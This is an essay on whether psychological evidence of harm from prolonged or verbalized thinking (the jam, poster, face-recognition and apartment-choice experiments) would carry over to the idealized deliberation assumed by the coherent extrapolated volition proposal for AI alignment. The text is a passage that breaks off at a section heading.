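# Would the harms of human overthinking carry over to idealized extrapolated deliberation?

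## Extrapolated volition, subjective time and overthinking

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a very powerful artificial intelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were better placed to know what they want, and act on that rather than on the wishes people express now. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), while at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He asks the AI to imagine, among other improvements, that people think faster, which most later writers take to include thinking for longer. Psychologists have found tasks on which people who think longer judge worse. The harm might come from fatigue and forgetting, in which case an idealized thinker would escape it, or from something about prolonged thought that rest and better memory would not fix.

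### The four conditions

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew what was inside. Extrapolation is the step from the decision to the volition, in which someone pictures an altered Fred and works out what he would choose. The changes made to Fred are idealizations. Adding one fact changes Fred so little that nobody notices the step. But if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to write the code of a friendly AI, he needs years of schooling, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain.

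For humanity as a whole the paper names four idealizations, in wording that Yudkowsky himself calls poetic:

- People "knew more". This is the case of Fred and the boxes.
- They "thought faster". The illustration is a plan for getting hold of a banana, which the next part takes up.
- They "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts others. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Turn the hatred down and he repudiates the plan, so the murder forms no part of his volition.
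- They "had grown up farther together". The extrapolation takes in people's dealings with one another, and so does not give the person each would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell.

Under further clauses, the AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes agree, and people have a say in how the extrapolation should be done.

The paper describes more than a way of correcting factual mistakes, to which a worry about overthinking would hardly apply. Yudkowsky describes his own search for moral answers as "chipping away at the question, waiting to be struck by a good idea", and says he intends CEV to extrapolate this chipping. Because CEV would extrapolate an activity carried on for a long time, whatever goes wrong when people chip away at a question for too long is a possible fault in its output.

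### Speed, time and ability

In the banana example, a person plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Yudkowsky supposes that "if you spent an extra week thinking about the problem", you would see and prefer a simple way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He then declares, arbitrarily by his own account, that "think faster" also covers thinking smarter, meaning straightforward extensions of a person's existing mental processes to more computing power or more neurons.

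In the example, the planner gets a week, which is more time, and the extension that follows gives him a better brain, which is more ability. Neither is an increase in speed. Changes in speed, time and ability have different effects on a conclusion.

Speed alone doesn't change what a thinker concludes. A planner who would settle on the ropes and sticks after an hour's thought would settle on them after 3.6 seconds if he ran a thousand times as fast. Speed matters when something outside the thinker sets a deadline, because he can fit in more thinking before it. More subjective time, meaning time as counted by the thinker's own sequence of thoughts, can take him on to the teddy bear. Greater ability makes each step better, so a cleverer planner might see the teddy bear within a minute and not need the week.

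The relation between speed and time is a division. If a thinker lives through *T* years of subjective time while running *S* times as fast as an ordinary person, the years that pass outside are

*T* / *S*.

A thousand subjective years take about 36.5 days of outside time at a speedup of 10,000, and less than nine hours at a speedup of a million. The extra week with the banana takes about a minute at 10,000. The speedup greatly shortens the wait for people outside, but the thinker still lives through all 1,000 years, including the arguments he takes up, forgets and comes back to. Increasing *S* doesn't reduce *T*, so any harm that builds up with the amount of thinking depends on *T*, not *S*.

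The same holds if the AI predicts the result by some shortcut instead of running a sped-up person. The prediction may take any amount of outside time, but the AI is still predicting the result of a thousand years of thought.

The purpose of so much subjective time is to let people consider more arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page with Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, rewrites the second condition so that people "think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments". In the page's example, a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over the long run. The essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes the kind of mistake that such a talk would correct, in which a person generalizes wrongly about what matters in itself because the valid arguments against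 the generalization are hard to find. A longer search finds more of these arguments, but it also finds more bad ones, and how well a thinker handles those depends on more than the hours available.

In a signed note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky doubts that baseline humans should try to implement CEV, "even given long times to deliberate at baseline human intelligence". He is referring to the people who would build CEV, not the people whose volition it would extrapolate, but the remark still implies that long deliberation does not make up for a lack of intelligence.

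Later descriptions of CEV still include extra time. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) explains it as what humanity would want if, among other things, we were more intelligent, wise and knowledgeable and "had more time to deliberate", listing time separately from intelligence. The *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, last edited in April 2026, keeps the old wording, including "thought faster". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also reads CEV this way, and objects that it attributes all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little computing power, too little "time to think", or impulses that our best selves would reject.

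### What counts as overthinking

Overthinking here means thinking about a question for so long that one's judgment gets worse by a stated standard. If *Q*(*t*) is the quality of a judgment after *t* hours of thought, and *Q* peaks at *t*\*, then a person who keeps thinking past *t*\* and ends with a lower *Q* has overthought.

This sense of "overthinking" is narrower than the everyday one, which also covers fretting over a trivial choice. Resource-rational analysis, which weighs the expected benefit of another step of thought against the time and other resources it uses, helps distinguish the two. Suppose the resources used by an hour of thinking are worth *c*. A sensible person stops when the next hour would add less than *c*, though *Q* may still be rising at that point. Someone who continues wastes time but doesn't make their judgment worse. For an idealized thinker with centuries to spare,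 *c* is roughly zero, so this reason to stop disappears. Having time to spare doesn't affect whether *Q* later falls.

It is hard to show that more thinking eventually makes answers worse, because hard problems both take longer and go wrong more often. Slow answers would therefore tend to be worse even if every minute of thought helped. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) addresses this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, for both people and language models. People's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, while the reverse was true for the models. This still doesn't establish causation, since a long attempt may have failed because of its length, or may have run long because the solver was stuck from the start. Experiments that assign the thinking time provide better evidence. The paper proposes one that would give models set amounts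 of computation to find out when more of it still raises the chance of success.

A study also needs something to measure *Q* with. Four standards of quality do most of the work:

- *A known right answer.* The diamond is in box B, or the forecast came true.
- *Expert ratings.* The study compares people's judgments with those of trained judges, and a judgment is worse the further it lies from theirs.
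- *Later satisfaction.* The researchers go back to people after some time and ask whether they are still happy with what they chose.
- *Consistency.* A person answers the same question twice, or several connected questions, and contradictions count against the answers.

A choice can meet one of the four standards and fail another. A person may be perfectly consistent and still wrong, or delighted for years with a choice that every expert considers bad. In reports of overthinking, "worse" always means worse by one of these standards, so a reader who distrusts that standard need not accept the finding.

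### Values have no answer key

None of the four carries over easily to the values that come out of an extrapolation. There is no known right answer to compare those values with. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should train for targets they can check against something outside anyone's preferences, such as factual accuracy, which can be checked against reality, and competence, which can be checked against outcomes. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since the test of a correct result is still what humanity would want. Qualified experts are just as hard to find, because to rate the conclusions of a thousand years of moral thought, an expert would need to know where such thought ought to lead, which is what the extrapolation was supposed to find out.

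Later satisfaction looks more promising, since Yudkowsky wants CEV to prevent predictable regret, among other things. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns it into a formal criterion called reflective endorsement, which requires that the person support the course of events an AI brings about, judged by the preferences they hold at the end, at time *T*. The paper acknowledges that the verdict depends on the choice of *T*. This becomes a serious problem over a thousand years, because the deliberation being judged also shapes the person's final preferences, and someone warped by it may well approve of the warping.

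One can check answers for consistency without knowing which one is correct. This rules out some answers but seldom leaves only one. Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He can become consistent by giving up any one of the three preferences, and the requirement of consistency does not determine which.

One response is that extrapolation never needed an outside standard. According to the Alignment Forum's *normative extrapolated volition*, an account of the moral theory behind CEV, what is right for a person just is the result of extrapolating that person, so it makes little sense to ask whether a correct extrapolation came out wrong. But the account allows time for more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain", and it mentions spinning patterns of pixels that might change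 someone's mind without giving them a reason. The person has to supply the conditions that separate valid arguments from ones that "merely change our minds". So a thinker can still go astray on this view, judged by what the person would accept as a fair way to be persuaded.

Other writers doubt that there are underlying values to discover. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) presents CEV as one case of a general belief that something "true and deep", such as a coherent set of values beneath our disagreements, awaits discovery. If that belief is false, longer thought can't bring us closer to such values. It can still lead to values that are worse by the thinker's own standards, and that may be the only sense in which values can be worse.

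### Removing the limit

Whether the harms of overthinking carry over depends on which of its causes in humans would still operate in the deliberation that CEV extrapolates. The experiments cannot test this directly, since all their subjects have ordinary human brains. For each harm, though, one can identify the mechanism that produced it, then imagine the thinker with the same values but without the limit that the mechanism depends on, and ask whether the harm would still occur.

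The banana planner might end his extra week with a worse plan than he began with. If he worked everything out in his head and lost track of which rope went where, a larger memory would fix the problem, so its cause was a removable limit. But if he favours whichever plan he considered last, the problem is structural. Even with unlimited energy, memory and time, he would keep switching plans, and his final choice would depend on when he happened to stop.

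Another answer is that the harms of overthinking would not carry over if the extrapolation also changed something besides how long a person thinks. Suppose a man dislikes teddy bears and spends a week inventing objections to them. More time would only bring more objections, but the harm would go away if the extrapolation changed his dislike or his habit of arguing on its behalf. Similarly, Yudkowsky's Fred repudiates murdering Steve because the extrapolation diminishes his hatred, which falls under the third condition of CEV, and not because he has an extra week to think. Anyone who gives this answer has to specify the further idealization, whether it is more facts, more self-knowledge or a calmer temper.

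An extrapolation that only added a thousand years would not improve the planner's memory, even if that limit could be removed, so he would keep losing track of his ropes. CEV's second condition helps him only if "thought faster" means the better brain rather than just the extra week.

The test's main weakness is that much of it is imagined. Where experimenters have actually lifted a limit, by letting people rest or keep notes, their results should count for more than guesses about an idealized mind. It is also not always easy to tell a limit from a value. Someone who grows bored with a moral question after a month may lack stamina, or may have found that he doesn't care much about it. Removing the boredom would let him think for longer, but it might also change what he cares about.

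## Explaining preferences in words: the jam, poster and face experiments

In several of the best-known experiments on harmful thinking, some participants explain why they like or dislike something before judging it, while others judge it without explaining. The explainers often do worse. One possible cause is a verbal bottleneck, in which people lose the considerations they can't put into words. Another is that people give more weight to the considerations they can state and defend, and less to the rest. A thinker with direct access to its own reactions would have no bottleneck. But it might still shift its weighting if, like a simulated person who argues with himself for years, it reached its conclusions by giving reasons.

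### Jams and courses

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two experiments. In one, 49 college students tasted strawberry jams and rated how much they liked them. Before rating, about half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about an unrelated decision, their choice of university major. Wilson and Schooler judged the ratings by how closely they agreed with those of experts. According to the trade magazine Game Developer, the experts were professional tasters who had rated 45 jams for *Consumer Reports* on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness, aroma and spreadability.

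The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives the correlations between the students' ranking of five jams and the experts' ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons, which counts as high in psychology, and 0.11 for those who did.

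In the other experiment, 243 students read detailed information about nine psychology courses and chose among them, according to *Thinking Too Much*, a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses. Some participants only read the information. Others also wrote down why they would or would not take each course, and a third group rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. Both kinds of analysis made students less likely to register for the highly rated courses than those who only read, but no more likely to register for the poorly rated ones. Rating every detail worsened choices more than giving reasons did. The students who gave reasons did not differ significantly from those who only read in how they rated the courses, so the evidence against giving reasons is weaker here than with the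 jams.

Wilson and Schooler propose that giving reasons can lead people to focus on, and choose by, criteria that are not the best ones. They also propose that rating every attribute can make people's judgments more moderate, so the options look more alike.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a student values a course at

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄,

where each *x* is a score out of ten for one attribute and each *w* is the weight she puts on it. Course A has an excellent teacher (9), an awkward hour (3), a long reading list (4) and an unpleasant exam (4). Course B has a poor teacher (4) and scores 5 on everything else.

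| | Teacher | Hour | Reading | Exam | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights without analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Weights after giving reasons | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Weights after rating every detail | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 4.75 |

It is harder to explain what makes a teacher good than to write down that a class starts at eight in the morning. So when the student gives reasons, she puts more weight on the hour and the reading, and switches to B. When she rates every detail, she gives them all the same weight. She still prefers A, but by 0.25 instead of 3.1, so a small accident could now switch her to B.

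The flattening matters for Arbital's version of CEV because people in it consider all the arguments, much like the student who stops at every detail. A perfect memory would let them recall every argument, but it would not help them judge how much each should count.

### Doubts about the jam experiment

Newell and Shanks, in the MIT Press Reader, think that people have concluded too much from the jam experiment. The students' ratings agreed closely with the liking they had expressed in their reasons. The reasons may have changed their minds, but the students may also have suspected that someone would check the ratings against the reasons, and so made the two match.

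The timing of the explanations may also have affected the results. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have mixed up the tastes and written about whatever they still remembered. A footnote in the original paper mentions five students who explained each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five students are too few to settle the question, but if the result held in a larger group, much of the harm would come from poor memory for tastes, a limit that idealization could remove.

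The jam experiment treats the verdict of the *Consumer Reports* tasters as correct, and those tasters went through 16 characteristics one by one. Analysis by attributes therefore can't be bad for everybody. Newell and Shanks suggest that expert tasters have a vocabulary that ordinary students lack. If so, the harm depends on training.

### Regret over posters

One can also object to using experts as the standard at all. If a student prefers a jam that the experts dislike, and goes on enjoying it, nothing has gone wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and designed an experiment that used participants' own later satisfaction as the standard.

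In the poster experiment, 43 female undergraduates looked at five posters. Two showed paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters on a nine-point scale. The experimenter then surprised them by saying that each could take one home.

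Women in the control group, who did not explain their preferences, gave the Monet an average of 7.48 and the Van Gogh 6.62, and no humorous poster averaged above 4.00. Among the explainers, the Monet fell to 6.59 and the Van Gogh to 5.50, while the humorous posters averaged between 4.83 and 6.17. The women's choices showed the same pattern, with 20 of the 21 in the control group taking a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 explainers.

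A different experimenter telephoned them at the end of the semester, on average 25 days later, and reached 40 of the 43. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what price they would want for it. On a standardized scale, the control group averaged 0.26 and the explainers −0.26, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. When they chose, the explainers had liked the poster they were about to take as much as the control group liked theirs, so their disappointment came later.

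This design meets the objection about taste because each poster is judged by the woman who chose it, not by an expert. It also avoids some of the problems with the jam study. The women had the posters in front of them while they wrote, so they didn't have to explain a fading memory. The experimenter threw the written reasons into a bin before the ratings began, and the women rated and chose in private, which gave them less cause to try to look consistent. People also usually like a thing more once they have chosen it, so the explainers' regret appeared despite a tendency in the other direction.

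Wilson and colleagues argue that explaining changes how a person evaluates things only for a while, which is why the later judgment should overrule the earlier one. The woman at home doesn't list reasons every time she passes her poster, so the reasons fade, her usual way of looking at pictures returns, and judged that way, the cat on the rope is a poor choice. If so, later satisfaction works as a test here because the deliberation had stopped. The difficulty with the standard of reflective endorsement in *Constructive Alignment* was that deliberation also shapes the preferences later used to judge it. That influence could wear off during the poster owners' three weeks of ordinary life, but a simulated person who argues for centuries without such a break might never come to regret a bad conclusion.

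One result fits this explanation badly. If regret comes from choosing for temporary reasons, explainers who took a humorous poster should feel it, and those who took a painting anyway should not. The six explainers in the follow-up who had taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45. But the 14 who had taken a painting averaged −0.10, below the 0.23 of the control women who took one. The groups are too small to support a strong conclusion, and some explainers may have switched from one painting to the other. Still, the finding that explainers ended up less happy is better supported than this explanation of it.

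Unlike the research on faces, the jam experiment in *Thinking too much* and the poster experiment in its successor don't seem to have had a large direct replication, and with samples of 49 and 43, the size of both effects remains uncertain. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* does cite further reports of harm from thinking too much, by Wilson and LaFleur (1995) and by Halberstadt and Levine (1999).

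### Describing a face

Verbal overshadowing is a drop in people's ability to recognize something after they have described it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported it in 1990, in experiments where the right answer was known. Participants watched a film of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber while others did an unrelated writing task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a photo lineup. In the first experiment, people who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out.

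Later studies tended to find a smaller effect, about 12 points in a meta-analysis, and journals may have favoured studies that found an effect. In 2014 Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories, using the original 44-second film and a single protocol (*Registered replication report*). Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, then worked on a crossword for 20 minutes. They then saw eight faces and could answer that the robber was not among them.

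The protocol mistakenly put the description before the crossword, whereas in the first 1990 experiment it came after. When one of the laboratories noticed, the organizers decided, before anyone had analysed the data, to add another round with the crossword first. The mistake was useful because it gave two timings to compare.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Original effect | Replication effect (95% confidence interval) |
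|---|---|---|---|
| Film, description, crossword, lineup | 31 | −22 points | −4.01 points (−7.15 to −0.87) |
| Film, crossword, description, lineup | 22 | −25 points | −16.31 points (−20.47 to −12.14) |

With the description just before the lineup, every laboratory found a loss. With the crossword in between, no single laboratory could rule out an effect of zero, and the small loss emerged only when the researchers pooled the data. (The original experiment with that order had used a gap of 10 minutes, not 20.)

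The comparison doesn't settle why timing matters, because moving the crossword changes both the wait between film and description and the wait between description and lineup. If the second wait is responsible, the harm from describing a face mostly passes within 20 minutes, much as the poster owners' reasons apparently faded over weeks.

It is also uncertain whether describing a face damages the memory of it. When people who had described the robber made an error, they less often picked a wrong face and more often said he was absent. Alogna and colleagues point out that describing may make people more reluctant to pick anyone, which would reduce correct picks even if their memory were undamaged. Lineups without the robber would help tell the two explanations apart, but this experiment had none.

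### Words or weights

The face experiments most cleanly isolate the bottleneck, because people describing a robber's face didn't have to justify anything and so had no reason to favour features they could defend. If the description does interfere with memory, an idealized thinker who could compare the filmed face directly with each face in the lineup would not need words, so removing the limit would also remove the harm.

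For preferences, the evidence points more toward a shift of weight than a loss of information. If explaining only lost information, the explainers should have had vaguer preferences, with ratings bunched together and less confidence. Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference in bunching, and their earlier studies had found no drop in confidence. Instead, the explainers' preferences moved toward the humorous posters, and their written reasons also favored those posters. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, while the two numbers were about equal for the paintings. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated with her later ratings at 0.93.

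The course experiment supports the same interpretation. The students who rated every detail did worst, even though the details were already written down and they had little to put into words. If the poster owners' original taste really did return within weeks, they had only stopped relying on it for a time, not lost it.

The bottleneck still matters, because it helps determine which considerations get the most weight. People looking at a Monet may think of the dull subject, a haystack, and some unpleasant colours, but not be able to name what pleased them. Better access to their own reactions would give them a more accurate list, and two findings suggest that this would help. According to Wilson and colleagues, people who attend to how they feel without trying to explain it don't show the same disruption. Explaining also did less harm to women who had taken more art courses. Their satisfaction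 was 0.14 in the control group and −0.02 among explainers, compared with 0.21 and −0.54 for women with fewer courses. The statistical support for that difference is mixed, but an earlier study of political attitudes found the same pattern, with explaining changing the views of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot.

CEV's "knew more" condition could therefore remove part of the harm, especially if it covers knowledge of one's own mind. How much it would have to remove is disputed. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* describes mixed results from tests of whether people know how they choose between options with several attributes. Some older tests probably misjudged how well people know their own choice processes, because they relied on the assumption that everyone chooses by maximizing expected value, when people often use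 shortcuts.

Less reassuringly, an expert's preference might also survive explanation simply because he always has supporting reasons ready, whatever the preference is based on. In the poster study, the better-educated women gave mostly consistent reasons about the paintings, so explaining gave them little cause to change their minds. Wilson and colleagues add that reasons agreeing with a person's first reaction do no harm even when they are false.

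Even perfect self-knowledge would not be enough if the deliberation took only arguments into account. A simulated woman might know exactly which blur of green in the Monet she responds to, then spend a year debating the posters with herself under a rule that each side must back its case. She can say a good deal for an encouraging caption, but all she can say for the blur of green is that she likes it, which does not count as a reason under that rule. To prevent a shift toward the captioned poster, the extrapolation would have to let reactions count before anyone has justified them. Extra memory or extra years would not change how she deliberates in this way.

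Such a rule has a drawback. Wilson and colleagues assume that people left alone usually weigh things well, which is plausible for posters. But they also say it would be good to change some reactions, such as racial prejudice, by examining the reasons behind them. A man who feels uneasy about a neighbour of another race, and can't defend the feeling, ought to give it less weight. Yet favouring reactions that can be defended is also what made the choice of posters worse. Three weeks with a poster on the wall showed which reaction the women could live with, but no comparable test for values settles whether an undefended reaction is a prejudice or a perception that nobody has yet put into words.

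The researchers set out to vary the kind of thinking, and none of these experiments shows what happens as thinking gets longer. In the jam, poster and face experiments the control groups also wrote, but on other subjects, and in the replication with faces both groups wrote for five minutes. In the course experiment, the participants who only read may have spent less time than those who analysed their reasons, but the effect of extra time can't be separated from the effect of analysis. Wilson and colleagues allow that a longer and deeper analysis might not have had the same bad effects, but they also cite a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. If that pattern held over much longer periods, the harm would neither grow nor shrink with subjective time, even over a thousand years of giving reasons.

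## Too many details to remember: the apartment experiments

In the apartment experiments, some participants thought about a choice for a few minutes and others got no time to think, so the results bear on the amount of thinking as well as the kind. No one was asked to give reasons, and the proposed cause of harm is also different. A complex choice may involve more details than a person can keep in mind, so someone who deliberates ends up judging by the few they still remember.

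### Four apartments in Amsterdam

In *Think Different*, Dijksterhuis (2004) told 63 University of Amsterdam students that they would have to choose among four imaginary apartments. They then saw 48 statements on a screen, twelve about each apartment, in random order and for four seconds each. Apartment 2 had eight good features and four bad ones, such as an unfriendly landlord. Apartment 4 had four good and eight bad, and the other two had six of each.

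One group then rated the apartments immediately, on a scale from 1 to 10. A second group thought carefully about them for three minutes, in front of a screen that was blank except for a clock. A third group spent the three minutes on a task meant to stop them from thinking about the apartments. Digits appeared one per second, and the students had to press a key whenever a digit matched the one two places before it.

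Dijksterhuis measured how much higher each student rated the best apartment than the worst. Nobody chose an apartment in this experiment, though later accounts often say the distracted students chose better. Students did choose an apartment in a second experiment, and in a third they rated imaginary roommates.

| Experiment | Measure | No time to think | Deliberation | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
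| Apartments, 63 students | Best minus worst rating | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| Apartments, 94 students | Chose the best | 36.4% | 47.1% | 59.3% |
| Roommates, 145 students | Best minus worst rating | 2.08 | 2.72 | 3.15 |

Distracted students did best in all three experiments, but their lead over students who deliberated was statistically significant only in the roommate experiment. The table also gives little evidence of overthinking. Students who deliberated did about as well as those with no time to think in the first experiment, and slightly better in the other two. Dijksterhuis expected this, because he thinks that people who deliberate are also thinking unconsciously, and that the benefit of unconscious thought can hide the harm of deliberation.

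Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) developed these findings into a theory of unconscious thought. They hold that conscious thought is precise and follows rules, which suits simple choices, but that it can handle little information at once and gives too much weight to whatever stands out most. Unconscious thought supposedly handles much more information and weighs it better. On this theory, a person facing a complex choice should take in the information, do something else for a while and then decide.

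Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Dijksterhuis contrasts the 40 to 60 bits per second that consciousness can process with about 11 million for the mind as a whole. But 10 million of those belong to the visual system, which doesn't help people compare landlords. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which students read 18 sentences about a man named Jeroen and later recalled them. Distracted students more often recalled related sentences together, as if their minds had sorted them in the meantime.

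### Thinking for as long as one likes

The students who deliberated could not choose how long to do it. In *Boundary Conditions on Unconscious Thought in Complex Decision Making*, Payne, Samper and colleagues (2008) examined whether that mattered. Their participants chose among four lotteries after thinking for a long fixed period, thinking for as long as they wanted, or being distracted. When the lotteries were worth about the same, people who set their own pace did as well as those who were distracted, and both groups did better than people held to the fixed period. When the sizes of the prizes mattered more, people who set their own pace also did better than those who were distracted.

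According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Conscious vs. Unconscious Thought in Making Complicated Decisions*, the researchers' explanation is that people with "too much time to think" turned to less relevant information. That would be overthinking in the strict sense, and a better memory might not prevent it.

*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of both ideas. In the experiment, 399 psychology students chose once among four cars and once among four apartments. Each student deliberated before one choice and did word-search puzzles for three minutes before the other. The best option had nine good features out of twelve. Supporters of the theory had earlier pooled many studies to work out when distraction helps most, and this experiment met those conditions.

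The students picked the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzles and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, not a significant difference. Six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory had together found 62% after distraction and 31% after deliberating. Nieuwenstein and colleagues used those six experiments to estimate the effect the theory predicts. Their own data were 7.83 times as likely if distraction makes no difference as if that prediction were right.

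Deliberating longer made no detectable difference either. Half the students had to deliberate for three minutes, while the others could stop when they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The first group chose correctly 59.4% of the time and the second 56.9%. Payne and colleagues may still be right about lotteries, where people have numbers to work through, but their explanation doesn't seem to hold for cars and apartments.

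Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from comparable experiments with between 40 and 399 participants. On average, distraction helped by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.26). Of the 61 results, 45 were not significant, 12 significantly favoured distraction and 4 significantly favoured deliberation. The 12 came from the less precise studies, as we would expect if small experiments are published mainly when they find an effect. After a correction that fills in the presumably missing results, the average fell to 0.018 (interval −0.10 to 0.14). The correction depends on an assumption about which results are missing, but the large experiment, which doesn't rely on that assumption, also suggests little or no benefit from distraction.

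*Think Different* inspired the suggestion that physicians might also diagnose better after a distraction. According to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), published attempts to show this have had inconsistent results.

### How forgetting could reverse a choice

The idea that deliberation suffers from poor memory requires only that people form an overall impression of each apartment as they read, not that the unconscious does anything clever. Dijksterhuis describes an experiment by Betsch and colleagues (2001) that suggests they can. Participants watched advertisements while figures for five shares rose and fell on the same screen. Afterwards they had no idea what the shares had returned, but they could correctly pick out the best and the worst by how they felt about them.

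Suppose a student has formed such impressions of the apartments and then starts to forget the details. If someone asks her for ratings now, she relies on her impressions, which still reflect everything she read. But if someone tells her to think carefully first, she tries to recall the details, remembers only a few, and gives those too much weight because she leaves out the rest. After three minutes, she has replaced a judgment based on twelve features with one based on four. A distracted student has no chance to do this, so she relies on her impressions.

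Two invented apartments show how the ranking can change. The student values each by a weighted sum, as in the course example, but with twelve features, each scored +1 if good and −1 if bad.

| Feature | Weight | Apartment A | Apartment B | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 | +1 | −1 | |
| Rent | 5 | +1 | −1 | |
| Neighbourhood | 4 | +1 | −1 | |
| Light | 3 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| Heating | 3 | +1 | −1 | |
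| Transport | 3 | +1 | −1 | |
| Kitchen | 2 | +1 | −1 | |
| Storage | 2 | +1 | −1 | |
| Noise | 4 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| Landlord | 3 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| Stairs | 2 | −1 | +1 | |
| View | 2 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| **Value, all twelve** | | **16** | **−16** | |
| **Value, remembered four** | | **−6** | **6** | |

Her weights are the same in both sums, so her values haven't changed. She prefers B only because she remembers A's noise, landlord and view but has forgotten that A is large and cheap.

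The example assumes that she forgets the wrong things. If every feature mattered equally and she remembered four at random, there would be 495 possible sets of four. A would look better in 294 of them, the two would tie in 168, and B would look better in only 33, or one in fifteen. If she tossed a coin to settle ties, she would choose A about 76% of the time. If she remembered only two features, she would choose A 67% of the time. Random forgetting makes her choice less reliable as time passes, but it seldom produces a confident preference for the worse apartment. For that to happen often, she would have to remember misleading details better than others, as she might if complaints are more vivid than conveniences.

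Some evidence suggests that people who deliberate rely on fewer details. In the second apartment experiment, 26.5% of deliberators said they based their choice on a global judgment rather than on one or two specific features, compared with 55.6% of distracted participants. It is less clear that deliberators rely on the wrong details. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, Thorsteinson and Withrow included some neutral facts about each apartment, such as the kind of trees nearby. These made up 16% of what people recalled after deliberating and 22% after a distraction, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

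The account also predicts that people judge best right after reading, while the impression is fresh. In *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?* (Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet, 2009), people who chose immediately did as well as people who had been distracted, which suggests that the distraction added nothing to their first impression. But in all three of Dijksterhuis's experiments, students who answered immediately did worse than those who had been distracted.

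### Giving people the details back

The natural test is to let people deliberate with the information in front of them. Rey and colleagues gave people who deliberated a sheet listing all 48 features. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* summarizes work by Newell and colleagues (2009), who used a board that displayed everything. In an experiment with 155 participants, Thorsteinson and Withrow had people take notes as the features appeared. The table gives the share of people who chose the best option.

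| Experiment | Distraction | Deliberation from memory | Deliberation with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rey and colleagues | 63.3% | no such group | 50% (full list) |
| Newell and colleagues | 65.2% | 82.6% | 78.3% (full display) |
| Thorsteinson and Withrow | 56.8% | 48.6% | 70.7% (own notes) |

Only the notes clearly helped. People who took them chose the best car significantly more often than people who deliberated from memory, as the memory account predicts. One objection to the whole design is that it counts good features to decide which option is best, while a student who cares mainly about rent may reasonably choose an apartment with fewer of them. But the people who took notes also made the choices that best matched their own ratings of how much each feature mattered, which answers this objection.

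The other two results are weaker evidence against the account than they seem. Newell and colleagues' participants did very well from memory, so the display had no harm to remove. Rey and colleagues had no group that deliberated from memory, so 50% might have been an improvement on what such a group would have scored. Still, it was the lowest figure in their experiment, below the 80% for people who chose at once, though the differences were not significant. If the low figure wasn't due to chance, people can judge badly even with every detail in view.

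Notes also differ from lists because they record a judgment of importance: someone taking notes decides what is worth writing down while the impression is forming. A sheet of 48 features gives the landlord and the rent equal prominence, much like the exercise of rating every detail that made Wilson and Schooler's students choose worse courses. The notes may have worked mainly by leaving details out.

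### A thinker who forgets nothing

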